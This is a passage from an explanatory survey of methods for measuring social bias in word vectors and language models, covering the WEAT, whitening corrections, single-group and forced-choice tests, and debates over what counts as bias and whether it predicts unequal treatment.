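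The same relationship appears in BERT. *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models* (Wolfe and Caliskan, 2021) reports a rank correlation of 0.49 between how common a name is and how pleasant its associations are. Rarer names of racial minorities had more negative associations.

This is an error in a study of attitudes in tweets, because the score reflects how rare the names are and not what people wrote about them. If the tester is studying the model itself, the negative position of a rare name is a real property of the model, though it would be wrong to blame hostile text for it. A program that relies on the vectors may treat people with that name worse.

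Level 3 of the multilevel test can hint at such a cause. In GloVe, African American names have mean cosines between −0.01 and 0.02 with every list of pleasant or unpleasant words, while European American names have mean cosines between 0.08 and 0.18. The African American names are close to neither kind of word, probably because the training text contained too few examples of the names. Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe therefore suggest making the training text more representative rather than filtering it heavily.

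### Vectors that crowd together

In many models, most vectors point in nearly the same direction, so their cosines are high. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 because they share a large first coordinate. If the tester subtracts their average, (10, 0), before computing the cosine, the vectors become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1.

Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this crowding before they run the WEAT. They collect up to 100,000 vectors from a model, calculate the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ (a table of how the numbers in the vectors vary together), and replace every vector x with

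z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

This step, called ZCA whitening, shrinks the directions in which the vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little, until the variation is about equal in all directions. Ono and colleagues applied it to seven models and the ten original WEATs:

| Model | Mean cosine of random vectors, before | After | WEATs that changed significance, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
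| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.001 | 5 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.001 | 1 |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.002 | 5 |
| SimCSE-RoBERTa | 0.475 | 0.001 | 3 |
| SimCSE-BERT | 0.386 | 0.001 | 4 |
| GloVe | 0.192 | 0.040 | 1 |
| word2vec | 0.059 | 0.013 | 3 |

The SimCSE models are versions of RoBERTa and BERT trained further to spread out their vectors. Of the 70 results, 12 lost significance, 10 gained it and 48 did neither. Crowding can therefore exaggerate a bias as well as hide one, but its severity poorly predicts how many results will change, as the RoBERTa results show.

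There is good evidence that the correction helps the most crowded models. In GPT-2, the correlation between cosines and people's ratings of word similarity rose from 0.26 to 0.62 on one benchmark. The effect size for instruments and weapons went from −0.87 to 1.05. The negative value would mean that GPT-2 associates weapons with pleasantness more strongly than it does instruments.

In SimCSE-RoBERTa, however, the effect size for the same test fell from 1.47 to 0.15. Like the comparison of flowers with insects, this test has an expected answer, so the correction seems to have removed a real association. The 12 lost results, eight of them from tests of racial bias, are therefore hard to interpret, because the original scores may have been too high or the corrected ones too low. Ono and colleagues did not check whether basing the correction on a different sample of text would change the results.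 They recommend publishing corrected and uncorrected scores together, and warn against treating the lost results as evidence that models are less biased.

### Faults that better statistics can repair

Most of the problems with effect size and measurement can be at least partly fixed. Longer word lists prevent the automatic effect size of 2, and fixing the lists in advance prevents the tester from choosing words to get a particular result. Publishing the double difference alongside the effect size shows when the underlying gap is tiny. Scores from shuffled text show how much of a result comes from word frequency, and whitening reduces crowding among the vectors.

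None of these remedies can tell the five models in the first table apart, because each still produces a difference. Ethayarajh and colleagues propose replacing the WEAT with a measure that leaves out the division by the lengths of the individual word vectors. Under ideal conditions, for a pair such as "woman" and "man", it is proportional to

log [p(w | woman) / p(w | man)]

where p(w | woman) is the probability of finding the word w near "woman". The score that Valentini and colleagues prefer has the same form, and showed no clear dependence on frequency in the shuffled text. Both are better measures of the difference, but a shared association still cancels out of them.

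Testers can fix this fault by also publishing the four mean cosines. This takes almost no extra work, because a tester who has run a WEAT already has the cosines needed to calculate them. A reader can use the four means to work out both leans and the double difference, but not the effect size or its significance, which also require the scores of the individual words.

The four means are only as informative as the cosines they average. In the smaller version of GPT-2, the means all lie between 0.97 and 0.99, so we can learn almost nothing about any group from them. Whitening makes them more informative by subtracting the model's average vector. The corrected means therefore measure how close a group is to an attribute relative to that average, and any association that all the vectors share cancels out again.

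## Measuring one group alone or two groups side by side

The WEAT and the Implicit Association Test (IAT) are relative measures, which score one group against another, so whatever both groups share cancels out. An absolute measure avoids this by scoring a single group. Most absolute measures still subtract something, however, and they can miss whatever that subtraction removes.

### The Single-Category Implicit Association Test

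One version of the IAT includes only one group. In the test about age, participants sort good words, bad words and old faces. The old faces share a key with the good words in some blocks and with the bad words in others. Psychologists calculate the score as they do in the standard IAT, so it still compares two attributes. A person who links old people strongly with both good and bad words would score about zero, as would a person who links them with neither.

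Axt et al. (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, compared this test with the IAT and two other timed tests in 120,882 volunteers. Each session used one test and one of ten topics, both chosen at random. The single-category tests always used the stigmatised group, or women in the two tests about gender. On several topics the two methods seemed to disagree about people's attitudes:

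| Topic | IAT, average score | Single-category test, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.42 in favour of young people | 0.10 towards "good" for old people |
| Race | 0.35 in favour of White people | 0.14 towards "good" for Black people |
| Disability | 0.62 in favour of people without disabilities | 0.07 towards "good" for disabled people |
| Sexuality | 0.27 in favour of straight people | 0.20 towards "good" for gay people |
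| Weight | 0.48 in favour of thin people | 0.06 towards "good" for fat people |

Both columns can be true at once if people have positive associations with both groups but more positive ones with the favoured group. The Multilevel Embedding Association Test found this pattern for young and old people's names in GloVe vectors. But the second column is hard to interpret. If participants sort all faces faster when they share a key with good words, every score shifts towards "good", and there is no second group to cancel the shift. Axt et al. therefore warn that a score of zero is more ambiguous in an absolute measure than in a relative one.

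They also asked 25 questions on each topic, such as which policies people supported and how much contact they had had with the group. Of these 250 outcomes, the single-category test significantly predicted 76.4%, the IAT 59.6%, and the other two tests 49.6% and 24.0%. The single-category test's scores were less internally consistent than the IAT's on all ten topics, so its advantage probably doesn't come from more precise measurement. Axt et al. attribute the advantage to leaving out the comparison group, because people's associations with White or young people add variation to an IAT score that has little to do with how they regard Black or old people.

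The advantage is small in absolute terms. The average correlation with an outcome was 0.098 for the single-category test and 0.079 for the IAT, so either test accounts for at most about 1% of the variation in a typical outcome. The outcomes were also self-reported. In a later laboratory study of discriminatory behaviour, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*, Axt, Connor and colleagues (2026) found that indirect measures explained about 2.5% of the variation beyond what self-reports explained.

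### Baselines inside single-group scores

Some scores for language models also treat one group at a time. In the sentence "___ is a programmer", BERT gives the word "he" a certain probability, which partly reflects how readily BERT puts "he" into any sentence of this shape. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita and colleagues therefore hide "programmer" too, and look up the probability of "he" in "___ is a ___". They call this second probability the prior, and define the association as

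association = log (probability of "he" with "programmer" visible / prior probability of "he")

For a bias score they then subtract the association of "she" from that of "he". These invented probabilities show the effect of the prior:

| Word | "___ is a programmer" | "___ is a ___" | Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | 0.60 | 0.40 | ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| she | 0.10 | 0.20 | ln 0.5 = −0.69 |

The bias score is 0.41 − (−0.69) = 1.10. Without the correction for the prior, it would be ln(0.60 / 0.10) = 1.79. The correction subtracts ln 2 = 0.69 because this model is twice as likely to write "he" as "she" when no occupation is given.

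This correction makes sense for a question about programmers. *The BIAS Detection Framework* (2024) notes that the corrected score revealed significant bias in BERT where an ordinary WEAT on BERT's vectors had not. But if the question is whether the model treats men as the default person, the prior is the relevant measurement, and dividing by it removes it from the score. Even the association of "he" alone, without "she", compares "programmer" with whatever else BERT expects in the second blank. If "he" were equally likely with every occupation, its association with each would be about zero, however high that probability was.

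These figures also involve a comparison that isn't in any formula, because the probabilities of all the words that could fill a blank add up to 1. A higher probability for "he" leaves less for "she", and a model cannot give a high probability to every group in "___ are dirty". If the attribute fills the blank instead, as in "A pig is ___", the probability is divided among attributes, and "dirty" can be very likely after the names of any number of animals. Putting the attribute in the blank is therefore the better way to test for an association that several groups share.

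The single-group score of Swinger and colleagues has a baseline of its own, the average over all names and all attribute words in the tester's pools. They borrowed the idea from the single-category tests for people, partly to avoid a flood of comparisons, since 12 groups would need 66 pairwise tests. Their Lemma 2 has a second half that shows what the baseline does. In words, it is

g(X, A) = 2 × (share of names outside X) × (share of attribute words outside A) × g(X, A, other names, other words)

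The last term is an ordinary two-group comparison between X and the rest of the pool, so the single-group score is a two-group score multiplied by a number that depends only on the list sizes.

Suppose the pool is the 46 names that Takeshita and colleagues used in their study of animals, and A contains a tenth of the attribute words. For a group of six farmed animals, the multiplier is 2 × 40/46 × 0.9, or 1.57. For a group of 41 names, it is 0.20. If X contains all 46 names, the score is zero, even if all of them are very close to "killed".

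### One question about each group

With a chatbot, the tester can ask a question about a single group and count how often the answer is yes. This count is a level, since no other group's count is subtracted from it. *BiasAsker* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated such questions for 841 social groups and 8,110 properties taken from existing collections of biased statements. It also asks chatbots to compare two groups directly, for example by asking which is smarter. The researchers preferred positive wording because some chatbots had rules that blocked questions about who is "more stupid" but not about who is "smarter".

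Their terms run opposite to the ones used above. They call the bias that a chatbot expresses when it compares two groups "absolute", and differences between its answers to separate questions "relative". For the separate questions, they first calculate a preference rate for each group, which is the share of questions about the group that the chatbot answers in its favour. The relative bias is the variance of these rates:

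relative bias = average over the groups of (preference rate − mean preference rate)²

If a chatbot agrees 90% of the time that each of two groups is honest, its relative bias is zero. A second chatbot that agrees only 10% of the time for each group also has a relative bias of zero. Their preference rates differ, but the squared deviations from each chatbot's mean rate are zero in both cases, as is the result of subtracting one group's rate from the other's.

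Wan and colleagues tested eight commercial chatbots and two research models. GPT-3 gave biased answers to 25.0% of the direct comparisons, while ChatGPT did so for only 2.7%. On questions about each group separately, ChatGPT showed more bias than GPT-3, with an average variance of 0.0085 compared with 0.0032. For two groups, a variance of 0.0085 corresponds to preference rates about 18 percentage points apart. When asked in three ways whether short people are smart, ChatGPT agreed once, saying that they have to use their brains more to make up for their height. It never agreed that tall people are smart.

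The comparison between the two models is rough because the researchers had to enter the questions for ChatGPT by hand and tested it on fewer groups and properties. Still, it shows that a chatbot can avoid ranking groups yet describe them differently when asked about each one separately.

### Sorting words between Julia and Ben

The Word Association Test, which Bai, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, always presents two groups together. The prompt contains a shuffled list of words, such as seven about weddings and family and seven about offices and careers. The model has to write one of two names, for example Julia or Ben, after each word. The score is

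score = (share of family words given to Julia) + (share of career words given to Ben) − 1

Every word that does not go to Ben goes to Julia, so the share of career words given to Ben is 1 minus the share given to Julia. The formula therefore simplifies to

score = (share of family words given to Julia) − (share of career words given to Julia)

| Answer | Family words to Julia | Career words to Julia | Score |
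|---|---|---|---|
| Full stereotype | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 1 |
| Partial stereotype | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 0.29 |
| Every word to Julia | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 0 |
| Every word to Ben | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 |
| Reversed stereotype | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 | −1 |

A model that gives every word to Julia scores zero, although it never chooses Ben. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of words each name received, which is impossible here because Ben received none. But the paper's worked example, the row with 0.29, counts by word list as above, as do Apsel and Jones (2026) in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*.

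The test also cannot detect an association that both groups share. If a model links "edible" equally strongly with pigs and cows, it must still write one animal's name after the word. Over many runs it would perhaps write each name about half the time, as it would if it linked "edible" with neither.

Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one answer, GPT-4 assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black", for a score of 1. In another, it assigned five of seven humanities subjects to "girl" and five of seven sciences to "boy", for a score of 0.43.

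GPT-4's decisions were less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no than when it considered two people together. Asked about one person, it agreed that women should study science in 91% of cases and humanities in 100%. Across all topics, it agreed to give favourable roles to members of marginalised groups 97% of the time and to others 93% of the time. For unfavourable roles, it agreed 85% and 59% of the time. These separate rates are more informative than any single score because they show that the gap was mainly in unfavourable roles and that GPT-4 said yes to most proposals of every kind.

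*Measuring Implicit Bias* presents the Word Association Test as a counterpart to the IAT, which is meant to capture automatic associations. In *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving the test to people. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch from multicultural cities that borrows words from languages such as Sranan and Moroccan Arabic. Forty Dutch speakers each did four versions of the test, assigning words like "doekoe" (money) and its standard Dutch equivalent "geld" to names like Mohamed and Martijn.

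The average score was 0.84, and in 100 of the 160 completed tests people sorted every word according to the stereotype. They had apparently noticed the two kinds of word and two kinds of name, and matched them by a rule. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that, at least in this design, the test is mainly an indirect measure of explicit attitudes.

The same test gave average scores of 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, 0.80 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Qwen3-30B. Across the seven models and the different instructions, these scores correlated at 0.58 with the models' direct ratings of how strongly they link each variety with migrants. Among people, the correlation between the IAT and direct ratings was only 0.19. The models may therefore draw on the same associations in both tasks, which would make it misleading to call one task implicit and the other explicit.

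The Dutch result also affects how to read high scores. If a respondent works out the categories and then sorts by rule, a slight association is enough for a perfect score of 1. The score then shows the direction of the association but is a poor measure of its strength.

### Separate questions and forced choices in 2026

Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, gave chatbots the same material in both forms. In one example, a school needs a mathematics teacher. With separate questions, the chatbot answers yes or no to whether the school should hire Mary, and then to whether it should hire James. In the forced choice, the chatbot picks which of the two the school should hire. The prompt contains no information about who is better qualified.

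The researchers adapted five existing benchmarks to both forms, covering gender, race and religion. StereoSet and RedditBias contain stereotyped statements and their opposites. BBQ contains situations that leave open which person did something. DiscrimEvalGen has questions about who should receive an advantage, and DecodingTrust-Toxicity has questions about who is likely to have written an offensive sentence. The main analysis covers ten models with public weights, from 14 to 120 billion parameters, and the appendix covers nine more. The researchers ran every prompt 25 times on each model. When a prompt required a choice between options, they also swapped the order of the options, because chatbots often favour an option because of its position.

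Their score is the parity gap. For each benchmark, they call one option positive and the other negative, and calculate

parity gap = average over the items of (rate of answers favouring the positive option − rate favouring the negative option)

The parity gap, the difference between the two groups' rates, runs from −1 to 1. In a forced choice the rates add up to 1, so a gap of 0.72 means that the model chose one side 86% of the time and the other 14%. In separate questions the rates need not add up to 1. If a model answers "yes" both when asked whether men would write a given offensive sentence and when asked whether women would, the gap is 1 − 1 = 0. If it answers "no" both times, the gap is 0 − 0 = 0. The parity gap thus turns an absolute measurement back into a relative one, and anyone who wants to know whether the model disparages both groups needs the two rates of "yes".

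By default the prompts told the models to reason step by step, and the researchers repeated the experiment without that instruction. The table gives the average size of the gap for gender, ignoring its sign, calculated from the rounded results for the ten models:

| Benchmark | Separate, with reasoning | Forced, with reasoning | Separate, without | Forced, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
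| RedditBias | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| BBQ | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| DiscrimEvalGen | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

With reasoning, the forced choice produced a significantly larger gap than the separate questions in 46 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark. The difference was not significant in three, and the separate questions produced the larger gap in one. Results for race and religion were similar, with some exceptions. The preferences did not always go against the disadvantaged group. The models followed gender stereotypes on the first three benchmarks, but they favoured women in DiscrimEvalGen and overwhelmingly attributed offensive sentences to men.

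When the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer, the two forms did not differ significantly. If the prompt shows which candidate is qualified, a model can answer correctly in either form. The effect of comparison was therefore found only for questions with no right answer, though many real decisions between similar applicants come close to that.

Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the models as almost consistently unbiased when the questions are separate. This is true of BBQ and DiscrimEvalGen, but not of StereoSet or the toxicity benchmark, where the average gaps were already 0.38 and 0.65.

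### A hidden preference or a new one

These results may mean that comparing groups reveals a preference the model already had, as Marcuzzi and colleagues believe, or that it creates one by forcing a choice the model would not otherwise have made.

The choices are too regular to be arbitrary. The models' output often described the choice as random, but random choices would have landed on the same person or statement in about half of cases after the options swapped places. On StereoSet, the rate was between 59% and 82%. Rewording the prompt in 54 ways also changed the results less when the models reasoned. Instructions to answer at random had mixed effects. One model based on Llama kept its gap of 0.63 on StereoSet, while the gaps of the two newest Qwen models fell to −0.02 and −0.05, so at least those two could answer without showing the preference.

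A consistent preference can still be very weak. Suppose a model is asked about each candidate separately and answers yes to hiring James 96% of the time and Mary 94% of the time, a parity gap of 0.02. If the model then has to choose between them and always picks the candidate it accepts more often, it picks James every time and the gap is 1. The comparison then reveals a real preference but greatly exaggerates its size, much as a tiny difference in cosines can produce the maximum WEAT effect size.

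The results without reasoning suggest that much of the preference may arise while the model writes out reasons for choosing one side. If comparison alone were enough to reveal a hidden preference, the gap should be larger in forced choices even when the model does not reason. Without reasoning, it was not larger on average on StereoSet, RedditBias and the toxicity benchmark, though individual models differed. But a model that answers at once may simply pick whichever option comes first. Because the researchers tested both orders, this habit would produce a parity gap of zero and could hide a preference.

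The researchers also offered a third option, "Prefer not to answer". In BBQ, the ten models chose it in 80% to almost 100% of the comparisons. Marcuzzi and colleagues stress that the remaining answers were still skewed, so a high rate of abstention does not prove fairness. This is right, but the remaining answers can be very few. The 120-billion-parameter model abstained in 98% of cases and had a gap of 0.11 in the other 2%, so its bias in BBQ comes largely from the forced choice. In StereoSet, no model abstained more than 20% of the time, and the gaps hardly changed.

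*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparison can increase bias even when a model can give both sides the same rating. The study used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and one in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. They rated each tweet alone, and then both tweets of a pair in the same prompt.

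The models rated the tweets in African-American English more negatively in both conditions, and the difference was larger when they rated the tweets side by side. It grew further when the prompt named the dialects. However, the result for unlabelled tweets was not consistent across versions of Llama. Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both tweets of a pair the same rating. This reduced the difference for some traits when the models rated tweets alone, but did not reliably reduce it in side-by-side ratings.

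Because a five-point scale is coarse, side-by-side ratings may also magnify a small difference. A model that finds one tweet slightly ruder than another might give both a 3 when rating them separately, but a 3 and a 4 when rating them together. A tester could ask for separate ratings from 0 to 100 and check whether they predict the side-by-side ratings pair by pair. If they do, the comparison reveals a difference that the coarse scale had hidden; otherwise, the comparison probably creates the difference.

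The evidence so far suggests that some associations exist before the comparison, since many choices keep the same direction, but that their size depends heavily on the form of the question and on reasoning. A gap of 0.9 in a forced choice should therefore not be read as a strong prejudice, though it does predict lopsided results if someone uses the model to choose between people. Marcuzzi and colleagues advise companies to use separate questions where they can. That may well reduce unequal treatment, but it would not help if the model rejected both groups unfairly.

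### Reasoning that lowers the score

Apsel and Jones found the opposite effect of reasoning from Marcuzzi and colleagues. They ran the Word Association Test for 15 stereotypes, 50 times each, on four families of models with and without reasoning:

| Models | Average score without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 / o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
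| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The first two reductions are highly significant and the others are not. The result for Claude is the clearest because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models and may differ in ways other than reasoning.

Differences between the models tested may explain part of the disagreement. Marcuzzi and colleagues tested only models with public weights, and prompted them to reason step by step. Llama is the only family in the table that reasoned in response to such a prompt, and its score did not change. Since it did not rise, the choice of models cannot be the whole explanation.

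The tasks also differ in how many choices the model makes in one answer. In the Word Association Test, it assigns all the words together, so if it recognises a stereotype, it can give each name half of each list and score close to zero. In a forced choice between Mary and James, it gives one name per answer. To reach a parity gap of zero, it would have to choose Mary in some conversations and James in others, without access to its earlier choices.

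A second experiment fits this explanation. Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause" and "restore", which are neutral but usually appear near bad or good things. Reasoning did not significantly change these scores in any model family. Reasoning therefore does not seem to weaken associations in general, and GPT and Claude may have corrected their answers only where they recognised a social stereotype. Apsel and Jones accept that such models may score lower on this task and still show bias elsewhere. They suggest examining the models' written reasoning, which might show whether a model balanced its lists on purpose.

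## When an association counts as a bias, and whether it predicts treatment

One objection is that if bias means unequal association, a link that a model makes equally strongly with every group is not a bias, so a test is right to score it zero. The objection matters because researchers commonly define bias as an inequality between groups. *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (Bommasani and Liang, 2022) gives a more general definition, which helps show what the objection assumes.

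### Bias as a departure from a reference

Bommasani and Liang define social bias as how far the observed associations between a concept and several social groups diverge from a set of reference associations, which the tester has to choose. The reference can be an ideal, such as equal association with every group; a fact about society, such as the make-up of the American workforce; or a technical baseline, such as the text a model learned from. A translation system that exactly reproduces the properties of its training text has no bias relative to that text, but it may be heavily biased relative to another reference.

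The usual idea of bias as an asymmetry is then a special case, in which the reference is equal association. To measure bias against any reference, Bommasani and Liang first find the strength of the association between the concept and each group. They divide each strength by the sum of all the strengths, which turns them into shares, and add up the absolute differences between these shares and the reference shares. For two groups with strengths x and y, and a reference of one half each, this comes to

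bias = |x − y| / (x + y)

Suppose "crime" has a strength of 0.40 with each of two groups. Both shares are one half, so the bias is zero, as it would be if both strengths were 0.04. Changing the reference would not distinguish these cases, because converting strengths to shares removes their overall level. Adding a third group with a strength of 0.10 helps. The shares become 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11, and their distance from a reference of one third each is 0.44.

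The definition is broader than this method, since a reference does not have to consist of shares. A tester could require that an ethnic group's name make "criminal" no more likely than the word "person" does. Two groups that both exceed this limit would then both count as targets of bias, even if their names made "criminal" equally likely. The objection therefore depends on the extra premise that equality between the groups is the right reference, and Bommasani and Liang deliberately leave the choice of reference open.

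### Portrayals that demean every group

One reason to reject the extra premise is that a demeaning portrayal can harm a group even if another group is portrayed just as badly. Bommasani and Liang's own example of a harmful representation is a system that associates Muslims with violence. If the system associated Hindus with violence just as strongly, Muslim readers would still find themselves described as violent, and Hindu readers would now have the same complaint. Sotnikova and colleagues took a similar view in 2021. According to *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), they wrote that "identical model behavior across target categories is insufficient" and labelled a model's outputs for stereotypes by hand.

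Equal portrayals can also do unequal harm. Wang and colleagues assume in one of their tests that calling a Muslim a terrorist is more harmful than calling an atheist one, because the first remark matches an existing stereotype. On that assumption, a model that made both remarks equally often would do more harm to Muslims, but the difference between the two rates would still be zero.

On this view, it is hard to say how strong a bad association must be before it demeans anyone. News reports mention people of every kind in connection with crime, so a model will probably link "crime" with any group to some extent. Somebody has to set a limit, and that limit is itself a reference in Bommasani and Liang's sense. The two sides thus disagree about which reference to use, and a tester who publishes only a difference has chosen equality as the reference.

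### Crime, slaughter and oppression

The choice of standard changes the verdict on some fairly ordinary associations:

| Association | Compared with equality | Compared with the facts | Demeaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ethnic groups, both strongly linked to "crime" | No bias | Bias if the model exaggerates | Yes, for both |
| "Pig" linked to "slaughtered" far more than "dog" is | Bias | Little or none | Disputed |
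| One group linked to "oppressed" more than others are | Bias | None if the group is in fact more oppressed | Usually not |

Crime is the clearest case against using equality as the standard. But even a tester who judges a model by facts rather than ideals could object to a strong link between a group and crime, since most members of any large group are not criminals and the link may exaggerate the behaviour of a few.

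"Slaughtered" is harder to judge, because people do slaughter pigs in large numbers, and a model without that association would be missing a fact about farming. Unlike "dirty" or "greedy", the word describes what people do to pigs and attributes no fault to them. Takeshita and colleagues counted it as harmful, but they also objected to "harvested" because it hides the killing. By that reasoning, a model that replaced "slaughtered" with a euphemism would portray pigs less truthfully.

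The probability of a word in a blank does not show whether a model's output describes a practice or endorses it, though someone who thinks killing pigs is wrong can still object to a model that treats slaughter as the natural thing to mention about a pig. Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive tests, which are about how the world is, from normative tests, which are about how it should be, and from what they call correlation tests, which leave this unspecified. "It is a pig which is ___" is a correlation test. A descriptive version would be "What happens to most pigs on farms?" and a normative version would be "Is it acceptable to slaughter this pig?" The same model could give an accurate answer to one and an objectionable answer to the other.

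If a test counts "oppressed" as an unpleasant word, a model that associates it with a group would appear hostile to that group, although the association may come from text written in the group's defence. The association could still be demeaning if the model described members of the group only as victims. To distinguish such an association from hostility, a tester would need to report the results for "oppressed" and "criminal" separately instead of averaging them.

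### The dispute over prejudice in people

Psychologists have had much the same argument about the IAT. In 2004 Hal Arkes and Philip Tetlock questioned whether the race version of the test measures prejudice, since a person can associate a group with something bad without disliking the group or thinking it inferior. In *Are members of low status groups perceived as bad, or badly off?*, Uhlmann, Brescoll and Paluck (2006) found that responses usually read as antipathy towards Black people may reflect sympathy for them. However, they put the burden of proof on anyone who explains a score away with such "egalitarian negative associations", because automatic associations predict prejudiced behaviour.

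In *The Implicit Prejudice Exchange*, a reply to their critics, Tetlock and Arkes (2004) separate facts from moral judgements. A measurement can show that someone's reaction time fell from 3,290 to 3,260 milliseconds, but it cannot by itself establish that a person with such reaction times deserves censure for racism. They say they would revise their view if IAT scores were strongly associated with antipathy, rigidity and false beliefs about African Americans, or with unequal treatment of equally qualified people seeking jobs, housing or places at school. They also complain that some researchers can explain any result. These researchers take a positive correlation with stated prejudice as confirmation of the test, a zero correlation as evidence that it measures something different, and a negative one as evidence of repression.

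Banaji, Nosek and Greenwald (2004), in *No Place for Nostalgia in Science*, reply that an association can affect people's behaviour even if they don't endorse it. They cite a review of 86 samples in which IAT scores predicted group discrimination better than self-reports did. They also deny that prejudice requires antipathy. Attitudes towards women are mostly positive, yet employers and others discriminate against women, particularly when they depart from expected roles. This counts against any test that equates bias with closeness to unpleasant words, because associations that sound pleasant can also harm a group.

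In a later review, Uhlmann, Poehlman and Nosek (2012) compare three readings of automatic associations: as personal attitudes, as cultural knowledge that has little effect on behaviour, or as cultural knowledge that people use to guide their behaviour. They favour the first. The third is perhaps the most relevant to language models, because it shows how an association could influence decisions without being anyone's attitude. Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, doubt that the psychologists' division between implicit and explicit bias suits language models. That division depends partly on the difference between a society's shared beliefs and an individual's own, and a model learns from the writing of enormous numbers of people.

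The evidence on human behaviour has not settled the dispute. Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, report average correlations between implicit measures and behaviour of 0.14 to 0.28, depending on the review. They point out that these are comparable to the correlation between IQ and income (0.2 to 0.3), and that general attitudes rarely predict particular acts. For example, attitudes towards the environment predict recycling poorly, but attitudes towards recycling predict it well.

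Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues (2009) are more sceptical. In *Strong Claims and Weak Evidence*, they reanalysed two influential studies and found that adding the race IAT reduced prediction errors only very slightly. One study compared how White participants behaved towards a Black and a White experimenter. The original researchers had taken the results as a sign of bias against Black people, but in the reanalysis participants seemed to favour the Black experimenter. An IAT score in favour of White people therefore does not establish that the person treats White people better.

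### Questions for which equal answers are wrong

Equality is sometimes the wrong standard for treatment too. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models and found that a model that ignores differences between groups can get a perfect score on 32 of them. But the correct answer to some questions depends on the group. Under American law, for example, a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap, so a model that treated the two alike would get the law wrong.

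Wang and colleagues built eight sets of 2,000 questions each. In half of each set the right answer names one of two groups, and in the other half it is that the groups do not differ. They use two scores:

DiffAware = correct answers that name a group / all questions on which the groups differ

CtxtAware = correct answers that name a group / (correct answers that name a group + answers that name a group when there is no difference)

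These invented results, for 1,000 questions of each kind, show why they need both:

| Model | Names the right group when groups differ | Names a group when they don't | DiffAware | CtxtAware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always names a group, and the right one if there is one | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Guesses among three options | 333 | 667 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Never names a group | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

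The model in the last row would do very well on most of the older tests. Two of the ten real models, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o, scored at least 0.95 on existing fairness measures, where 1 is ideal, but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Models that did better on a general knowledge test also had higher CtxtAware scores, but not higher DiffAware scores.

Telling a model to be unbiased usually worsened its DiffAware score. In some cases, a model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but said that neither sex was after this instruction. Prompts encouraging models to notice differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware, so general instructions don't seem to be enough for a model to tell when a difference matters.

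Four of the eight sets rest on value judgements that a reader may reject, including one about affirmative action. Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the sets they find relevant instead of averaging all eight. They left out word associations because these have no right answer. A model needs to link women with shopping to recognise the stereotype, even though the link may look harmful, so zero is not always the best score on an association test.

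### From word associations to applications

An association matters more if it changes how a system treats people, whatever one calls it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020), an early study of word vectors, compared WEAT scores with the errors of programs that used the vectors to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. WEAT scores and unequal errors rose together only in very restricted settings. Often they were uncorrelated, and sometimes the correlation was negative. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues recommended testing applications directly and keeping the WEAT for studying bias in human writing.

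Part of the mismatch came from the word lists. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with lists drawn from the application tests, so that both measurements concerned the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed near zero for hate speech. Even where the WEAT score was 0, the pronoun program's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, still differed by about 0.1 between stereotypical and other sentences.

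The choice of test sentences also matters. One measure of gender information inside a model had correlated strongly with bias in applications when researchers took both measurements on the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) measured the gender information on a different dataset, the correlation disappeared, and the two measurements shared only 2.5% of their variation.

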